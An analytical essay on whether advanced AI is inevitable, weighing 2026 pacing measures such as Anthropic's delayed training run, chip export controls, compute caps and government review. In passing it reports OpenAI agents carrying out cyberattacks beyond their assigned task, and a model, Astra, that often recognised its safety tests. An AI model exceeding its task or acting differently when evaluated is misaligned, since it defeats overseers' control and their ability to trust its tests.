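Individuals clearly were not interchangeable at some moments in history, although determinists treat them as if they were. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning equipment indicated that five American missiles were incoming. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. A more obedient officer might have reported one and helped to start a nuclear war.

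Petrov's decision concerned the use of a weapon that scientists had invented decades before, so it isn't evidence that one person can change what people invent. But Bostrom's completion conjecture applies only if research continues, and a mistake by Petrov could have ended research for a very long time. An executive who releases a dangerous AI system could matter in the same way. More ordinary decisions have lasting effects only if later events amplify them, as when early users attract more users. Otherwise a rival releases much the same product a few months later.

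*Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to Mechanize, accepts much of the determinism, including the idea that the way a society produces things largely shapes how it lives. Rice farmers, for example, have to organise shared irrigation, while wheat suits family farms. But the essay points out that much of the world's water is in lakes, clouds and glaciers rather than the ocean, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish still exist despite all the incentives of the modern world.

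The Amish are a weak example of refusing technology, because the United States defends them and trades with them. A country that lived as they do would have no such protector. The essay's comparison with the British Empire is much better. America, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent eventually, since Britain was too small to hold them. America broke away quickly, Canada and Australia gained power slowly and peacefully, and in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. A prediction that the colonies would become independent would have been correct, but it would have left out most of what mattered to the people living there.

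The essay does not call for a general halt. It expects self-driving cars to save millions of lives, counts the deaths that delay would cause, and opposes stopping American AI progress unilaterally. It asks Barnett and colleagues to argue that faster is better, rather than claim that they are only going along with what would happen anyway. This is a fair demand, because if the technology's arrival date is not fixed, people who bring it forward are responsible for the difference they make.

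### Existing, spreading and going well

"Full automation is inevitable" can mean that machines able to do every job will exist, that employers everywhere will use them, or that both will happen and turn out well. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Only one developer, anywhere, has to succeed for the machines to exist, but to spread everywhere they also have to get past laws, customers' preferences and professions that protect their work. *Water Above the Ocean* predicts that the American Medical Association will fight hard to keep medical work for doctors. A national licensing law can protect that work even when a machine would be cheaper, as long as patients can't easily get treatment from abroad. Competition between countries weakens such laws only slowly when the work is a small part of the economy.

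Barnett and colleagues expect the result to be very good. They mention cures that could greatly extend people's lives and the possibility of ending chronic pain. But earlier in 2025, in an article that Drago quotes, Barnett put the chance that AI drives wages below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. His reasoning is close to Malthus's, except that machines rather than children add to the supply of workers. Companies can keep making AI workers while the supply of land stays fixed, so each extra worker eventually adds less. Wages could then fall to what it costs to run a machine, which may be less than it costs to feed a person.

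People could still live well without wages, from investments or public benefits. Mechanize argues that governments already redistribute income on a huge scale, although the rich would prefer not to pay. Drago replies that governments invest in people whose work they need, and points to countries that depend on oil revenue, where rulers have often kept the money and neglected the public. Mechanize cites Qatar as a counterexample. The comparison with oil states is imperfect because some were badly governed before anyone found oil, but it is good evidence that rulers don't share wealth just because there is plenty of it. Even if Barnett is right about competition and wages, full automation could make most people rich or destitute, depending on who owns the machines and what governments do.

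### What AI has paid so far

Companies are spending as if AI will pay. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts American spending on data centres and their computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that spending will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of the economy than past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications took. According to Epoch AI, the AI developer Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023.

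This spending is evidence of what companies expect, or of what they fear their competitors will achieve. It fits Dafoe's idea that people adopt in advance whatever they think competition will reward, though the companies may be wrong about what it will reward.

The gains so far are small. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because about three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. He calls the signs that using AI has raised productivity "debatable and not large." Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms use AI little or not at all, and that American productivity growth picked up mostly before the current kind of AI had spread. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom* argues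 that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms were using their existing capacity.

The forecasts are much larger. Senator Bernie Sanders has warned that AI could destroy perhaps 100 million American jobs in ten years. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Senate that general AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Carollo and colleagues are more restrained, but they also think most of the change is still to come and expect large, lasting effects on productivity. They say AI is already speeding up research, citing as an example the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

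Small gains from AI now don't rule out very large gains later. An employer still needs a person if a machine can do only nine-tenths of a job, so the savings may jump only when the machine can do the last tenth. National productivity figures are therefore a poor guide to how close full automation is, though they are a better guide to how little a country would have lost by refusing AI so far.

Companies can gain from a technology sooner than countries do. Carollo and colleagues note that the firms that make AI models have grown extremely fast. Embryo editing is similar, because it would earn a clinic money immediately but benefit a country only after decades. A government that wanted to hold AI back would face companies that would lose money immediately, even if the country as a whole had little to lose for years.

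### How many could build it?

The price of using AI is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price at which a model could reach a given score on standard tests, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye warn that tests are an imperfect proxy for real work. Their figures also measure prices rather than the cost of running the models, so part of the fall may come from companies accepting smaller profit margins or selling at a loss.

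AI is hard to resist because it is cheap to use, but leading models are hard to build. Training one can take tens of thousands of chips working together, and a handful of companies dominate this work in the United States. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. China's own chips are a partial alternative. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs on them, and Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

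Other developers follow the leaders closely, however. Many of them, especially in China, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The estimates of how far these lag behind the best closed models differ a good deal:

| Measure | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capability index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, recent models | 2–3.5 months |
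| Published tests | 4–6 months |
| Tests with secret questions | 8–10 months |

The second row comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* and the last two from *How far behind are open models?*. The lag may look shorter on published tests because some models were trained on the questions. One study puts the lag at its longest in December 2024 and the other puts it at its shortest a month later, so no single figure is very reliable, though all of them are under a year. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* adds that the best open models that run on an ordinary home graphics chip trail the leaders by a year or less.

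A lag of three or four months measures how quickly the followers can do what someone else has already shown to be possible, often with published methods and the leaders' models to learn from. If the leaders stopped, the followers might take longer than that to move ahead, because going first is harder. Nobody knows how much harder, because the leaders have never stopped for long enough to find out.

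Training a model is also easier to detect than using one. A data centre needs a large site and a lot of electricity, and Epoch AI could estimate Huawei's capacity from outside. But training a model of any given ability gets harder to detect as it requires fewer chips. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods make models three times as efficient each year. If that holds for training, a model that takes 30,000 chips today will take about 1,100 in three years and about 40 in six. Inspectors could keep monitoring the largest projects, but not everyone who later trains a model of the same ability.

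### Scoring AI

Different kinds of AI score differently on the five features that seemed to make restraint easier in other cases. As before, the scores are rough judgements.

| | Substitutes | Payoff | Capable actors | Detection | Harm to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models already released | Good, for most tasks | Fast, but small so far | Anyone with a good computer | Hard | Low |
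| New leading models | Partial | Fast for companies, uncertain for countries | Around a dozen companies | Fairly easy | Uncertain |
| Machines that can do every job | Disputed | Probably fast | None yet | Easy at first, then harder | Possibly very high |

Released AI models are like printing and encryption, which the authorities failed to control, because a model is a file and nobody can recall all the copies. New leading models are more like nuclear weapons, since few organisations can make them and the facilities are large. They may soon provide the missing test of whether people can hold back a technology that is very useful but also visible and hard to copy.

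Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize argue that restraint is possible when a technology has good, cheap substitutes. This rule is a problem for their argument about AI, because the obvious substitute for a machine that does a worker's job is the worker. AI therefore becomes impossible to refuse only when it is much cheaper than people or can do things that people can't. It has reached that point in some kinds of mathematics and science, but not in most jobs.

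Possible harm to the user most clearly separates advanced AI from the power loom. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. How much risk makes sense for them depends on how bad it is to lose. Suppose a rival is already racing, with a 10% risk of a disaster that ruins everyone. A country that joins has an even chance of winning, but raises the risk of disaster to q. Score winning as 1, disaster as 0 and a world in which the rival wins as v. Joining is better if

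(1 − q)(1 + v) / 2 > 0.9v

If v is 0.2, the country gains by joining as long as the risk stays below 70%, but if v is 0.8, the risk must stay below 20%. Competition therefore pushes countries towards dangerous AI only to the extent that their leaders believe losing would be harmful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about artificial general intelligence, similarly argues that losing the race is much less frightening if AI gives the winner no decisive strategic advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) goes further, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

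### Does expecting a race cause one?

If beliefs matter this much, the claim that AI is inevitable might help make it inevitable. Fisher and Severini argue that companies and states feel great pressure to get general AI first if they think it is certain to come. They write that if it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

This can be true only in races where the best choice depends on what the rival does. In a prisoner's dilemma, adopting is better either way, so beliefs about the rival change nothing. In the earlier game in which a treaty took 3 points from each adopter, refusing scored one point more than adopting if the rival refused, and one point less if the rival adopted. A country should therefore refuse if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to refuse. A persuasive essay that lowered its estimate from 60% to 40% would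 be enough to start the race. If AI is dangerous to the country that builds it, that danger could work like the treaty's penalty and make the country's best choice depend on what it believes its rival will do.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs and German interest in uranium. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) observes that Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb, so the Americans were racing against almost nobody. The mistaken belief that Germany was a serious rival helped start the race, but the project continued after Allied investigators learned the truth in late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly everyone else stayed.

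There is less evidence on AI. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that senators often shared the industry's view of AI as unstoppable. Nvidia's William Dally said the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush without law enforcers. Leach concludes that Blumenthal ruled out slowing AI down because he saw it as inevitable.

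That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Blumenthal was predicting what companies and politicians would do, and he could have made the same prediction without believing that technology follows a fixed path. Senators were also not just repeating what they heard from Dally, since Senator Cory Booker had used the image of the genie two hearings earlier. Leach is more persuasive in pointing out that the industry's witnesses described AI as inevitable but also as so fragile that regulation could stall it. The witnesses could reply that AI is certain to come somewhere and that only America's lead is fragile, but they would then be conceding that regulation affects who builds AI and when.

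Researchers could test the effect of belief more directly by giving some engineers and legislative staff an essay like Mechanize's and others an essay on an unrelated subject. They could then compare the two groups' willingness to take a job in automation or support a limit on AI. They could also ask company leaders in confidence what they would do if every competitor verifiably stopped. Leaders who would carry on are driven by profit, not by a belief that others will build AI anyway.

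News about rivals provides another test. If fear of China drives American spending, a credible report that China is further behind than people thought should reduce that spending, at least a little. Researchers could compare companies' plans and officials' speeches before and after reports like Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's data centre, published on 6 November 2026. They could also check whether news that a rival is catching up has a larger effect than news that it has fallen behind.

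## What have attempts to slow or redirect AI achieved?

In 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model to make it safer, and several governments restricted AI developers or proposed to. These attempts are recent, but they provide some evidence on whether anyone can steer AI. One way to judge them is by counterfactual delay, which is how much later a technology arrives than it would have without a given action.

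### How long a pause delays a technology

Suppose the leading company would reach a new capability in week 20, and its nearest rival L weeks later. If the leader pauses for D weeks, it gets there in week 20 + D, while the rival still gets there in week 20 + L. The capability exists as soon as either company has it, so

counterfactual delay = the smaller of D and L

If the leader pauses for six weeks and the rival is twelve weeks behind, the delay is six weeks. If the rival is only four weeks behind, the delay is four weeks and the rival takes the lead, so even a year-long pause would add no further delay.

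The formula assumes that the rival ignores the pause. If the rival instead pauses for R weeks, and loses another X weeks because it has no leader to learn from, the delay is the smaller of D and L + R + X. The formula also assumes that the leader stops completely. If the leader continues most of its research, it loses much less than D weeks.

A company that works more slowly and carefully might finish just as soon, because it could avoid setbacks that delay its competitors. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

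### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026), he came to this view because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. He thought "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

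In November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training a model, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, and that Anthropic will wait longer if its safety and security measures aren't good enough by January.

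WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei arguing that six weeks is a long time in this industry because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks now brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did then. Under the simple formula, Anthropic can delay for the full six weeks if its lead is longer than that.

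The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's delay of one training run will make dangerous AI capabilities arrive two to three days later. This is the median result from the group's model of AI progress (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate is so low because Anthropic is continuing its research during the delay. Losing 2.5 days over six weeks is equivalent to progress running about 6% slower during that period. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

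It could be further off if pretraining matters more than assumed in the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published a graph of how well models predict text after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say it shows remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. Still, a company that keeps most of its researchers working on better models should expect to delay them by much less than the length of the pause.

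Amodei also wants companies to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of several such policies.

| Policy | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
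| Wait 14 days with every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait 60–90 days with every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |

A wait repeated for each generation of models has a larger effect than a single wait, because each generation helps to build the next. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations would be needed once AI systems are improving themselves, in which case 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. But Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by only 37 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is nearly as good. Even 60-day waits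 would delay it by only about four months, well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Their result agrees with Lifland's, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so it isn't an independent check.

### What Amodei wants besides time

Amodei presents the pause mainly as a chance to protect Anthropic's models from theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as their developers intend. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) adds that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. These changes could reduce the danger even if the next model came out on its original date.

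He also hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. There is some evidence of such copying. Soon after he announced that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, OpenAI made the same commitment. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), reports that the companies have not given evaluators all the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets.

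Companies have more reason to copy an inexpensive practice than to copy a pause. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe because it often recognised their tests, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's rules also allow it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

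Outsiders can't easily check a pause, either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) objects that only Anthropic knew the original November date and only Anthropic will decide when it is ready to start. The blog accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors didn't see slowing down as ruinous. An index provider was adding the company that day, so many funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the pause.

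### Chips for China

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) reports that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The actual gap is smaller, at about seven months, largely because of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a better one.

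American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones even without the export controls, so the controls probably account for only part of the 16-to-1 gap in computing power. As a rough estimate, each of the four doublings in that gap adds a little over three months to the Chinese lag. If Chinese developers would have had a quarter of the Americans' computing power without the controls, the controls account for two doublings, or 6.5 months. Distillation recovers about half of that, which leaves about three months. If the gap without controls would have been 12 to 1, the same method gives less than one month.

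Chinese engineers also have more reason to save computing power when chips are scarce, just as British inventors had more reason to improve machines for Indian cotton. ChinaTalk accepts that Chinese engineers have found important ways to get more out of limited computing power, but says that American innovations far outnumber theirs. Smuggled chips weaken the controls further.

Export controls slow the followers rather than the leader, so by themselves they don't delay when a new capability first arrives. They increase L in the formula, which makes an American pause more effective because China would take longer to overtake the US.

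American developers are also trying to stop distillation themselves. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. It expects distillers to find ways around these measures. In coding, they can still learn from the programs a model writes and the steps it takes, because customers need to see both.

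### Washington, Brussels and London

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the government to require tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims one.

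The withdrawal delayed the use of two existing models by only 19 days, but it showed that a government can take a leading product off the market when one company runs it on its own computers. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company held back. Neither step would have worked on a model that people had already downloaded.

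The European Union has postponed some of its AI rules and tightened others. Its AI Act places duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, from 2 December 2026. Companies can no longer legally sell this service in the EU, though people can still make such images privately with a downloaded model.

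Britain has so far proposed principles for AI rather than a law. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants other countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. His office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that the compact should come before a British AI law.

Sorting these measures by what they steer makes it easier to see what each has changed.

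| Measure | What it steers | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late training run | When | Probably a few days' delay, and more staff on safety |
| Outside evaluators | Form, by checking how companies build models | Two companies take part, with less access than promised |
| Chip export controls | When, for Chinese developers | Somewhere between no delay and many months |
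| American early access and withdrawal | When and how people use models | 19 days without two models, and a limited release of a third |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Form and use | Postponed |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Whether companies can sell one kind of product | In force for a few days |
| Manchester Compact | Form and use | A proposal |

Only the nudification ban is meant to keep a product off the market permanently, and it covers one narrow use that many people want to stop and no country needs in order to compete. Outside evaluation and the transfer of staff at Anthropic may have changed how companies build AI. If that makes the models safer, it matters more than a few days' delay. None of the measures has stopped anyone from developing more capable AI. That fits what Barnett and colleagues expect, but no government has yet tried to stop this development.

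### Capping the computing power for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. The company could redirect that computing power to other work without switching any of it off. Each company would log the chip hours used by every job, sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and publish the totals. An independent auditor would check them.

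In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that limiting the first share to 15% from January 2027 would delay the rapid acceleration of AI research by a year. The company could use the rest for customers and safety research, so the cap would redirect its work as well as slow it.

Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any particular detail. One difficulty is that a percentage cap weakens as a company gets more chips. Once it has a little over four times as many, 15% of them provide as much computing power as 64% did before, so the cap would have to keep falling to hold research at the same level. A waiting period doesn't weaken in this way, and its effect grows as AI does more of the research. This may be why elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment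 lags*, would ideally combine the two, using the cap for an immediate slowdown and the waiting period for a lasting one.

Amodei would rather have an agency block a model that passes some threshold of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match, according to Diario TI. This restricts only the models that seem dangerous, whereas a cap slows safe and dangerous research alike. But someone has to judge whether a model is safe enough, and Lifland thinks the science of assessing these risks is too immature to avoid disputed decisions. OpenAI's testers, for example, couldn't say whether Astra was safe. A cap avoids this problem because an auditor can count hours of chip use without judging a model's safety.

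Pachocki proposes another measurable limit, in which developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they understand their models better. Larsen and colleagues think this would help, but that a company could cheat by, for example, training a model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, and so stay within the limit, while being extremely capable.

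### Slowing down alone or together

Amodei doesn't want the United States to stop developing AI, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk argues that the country could slow down considerably without losing its lead. On the scale used above, cutting the computing power for American research to a quarter would remove two doublings, or 6.5 of the 13 months of lead that come from having more chips. If distillation still halved the remaining lead, the United States would be about three months ahead.

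Chinese progress would probably slow as well, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for starting with American rules before an international agreement. ChinaTalk estimates that without American models and methods to learn from, Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of about seven. In the formula, L is seven months and X is about 6.5, so the longest delay the United States could achieve alone is a little over a year.

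Whether that is enough depends mostly on how much time safety research needs. It would cover the shorter end of Amodei's "year or two". Lifland thinks the work will take many years, in which case the United States can't gain enough time without China's cooperation. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

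The AI Futures Project has set out such an agreement, Plan A, in which the United States and China would stop advancing frontier AI for a couple of years and check that other countries were not cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* (2026) says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale because it needs leaders to set aside politics and personal interest. The first reactions to Amodei's much milder proposal support that doubt. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) reports that President Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins," and that China's *Global Times* called the idea an attempt to preserve American dominance.

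There has still been some cooperation. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A letter from 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but does not ask for a slowdown now. Neither the United States nor China could trust the other's promises until such tools existed, just as Argentina and Brazil needed inspections before they could trust each other's.

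American politics may also change. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), writes that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks Congress is more likely to pass stronger chip controls and requirements to protect models from theft. Legislators could pass both without giving up an advantage over China, because both would help the United States keep its lead.

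### Protection first

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones. It doesn't require anyone to give up a technology permanently, so it could work even if Bostrom is right that people will eventually obtain every important capability.

Suppose that in three years criminals will have AI that can break into most hospital computers, and that in four years hospitals will have adequate defences. Hospitals would be exposed for a year. Speeding up the defences by six months would halve that period, as would delaying the attackers' tools by six months, and doing both would eliminate it. A government can pay for better defences without persuading any rival to hold back, and companies can sell them.

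Fist, Khan and colleagues partly take this approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026). They want the American government to speed up technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption by AI, and technologies that would let rival countries check each other's compliance with an agreement. They are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they look for measures that would be worthwhile even if the dangers turned out to be small.

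Anthropic's 14-day wait works on the same principle. During the wait, its researchers may use the new model for safety and security work, but not to make future models more capable. These two kinds of work are hard to tell apart. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps whoever uses it first, and research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety or security.

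Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. This closes a loophole, but under a 15% cap, some useful safety research would have to compete for computing power with the development of stronger models. A looser rule would protect that research but give companies a reason to describe more of their ordinary work as safety.
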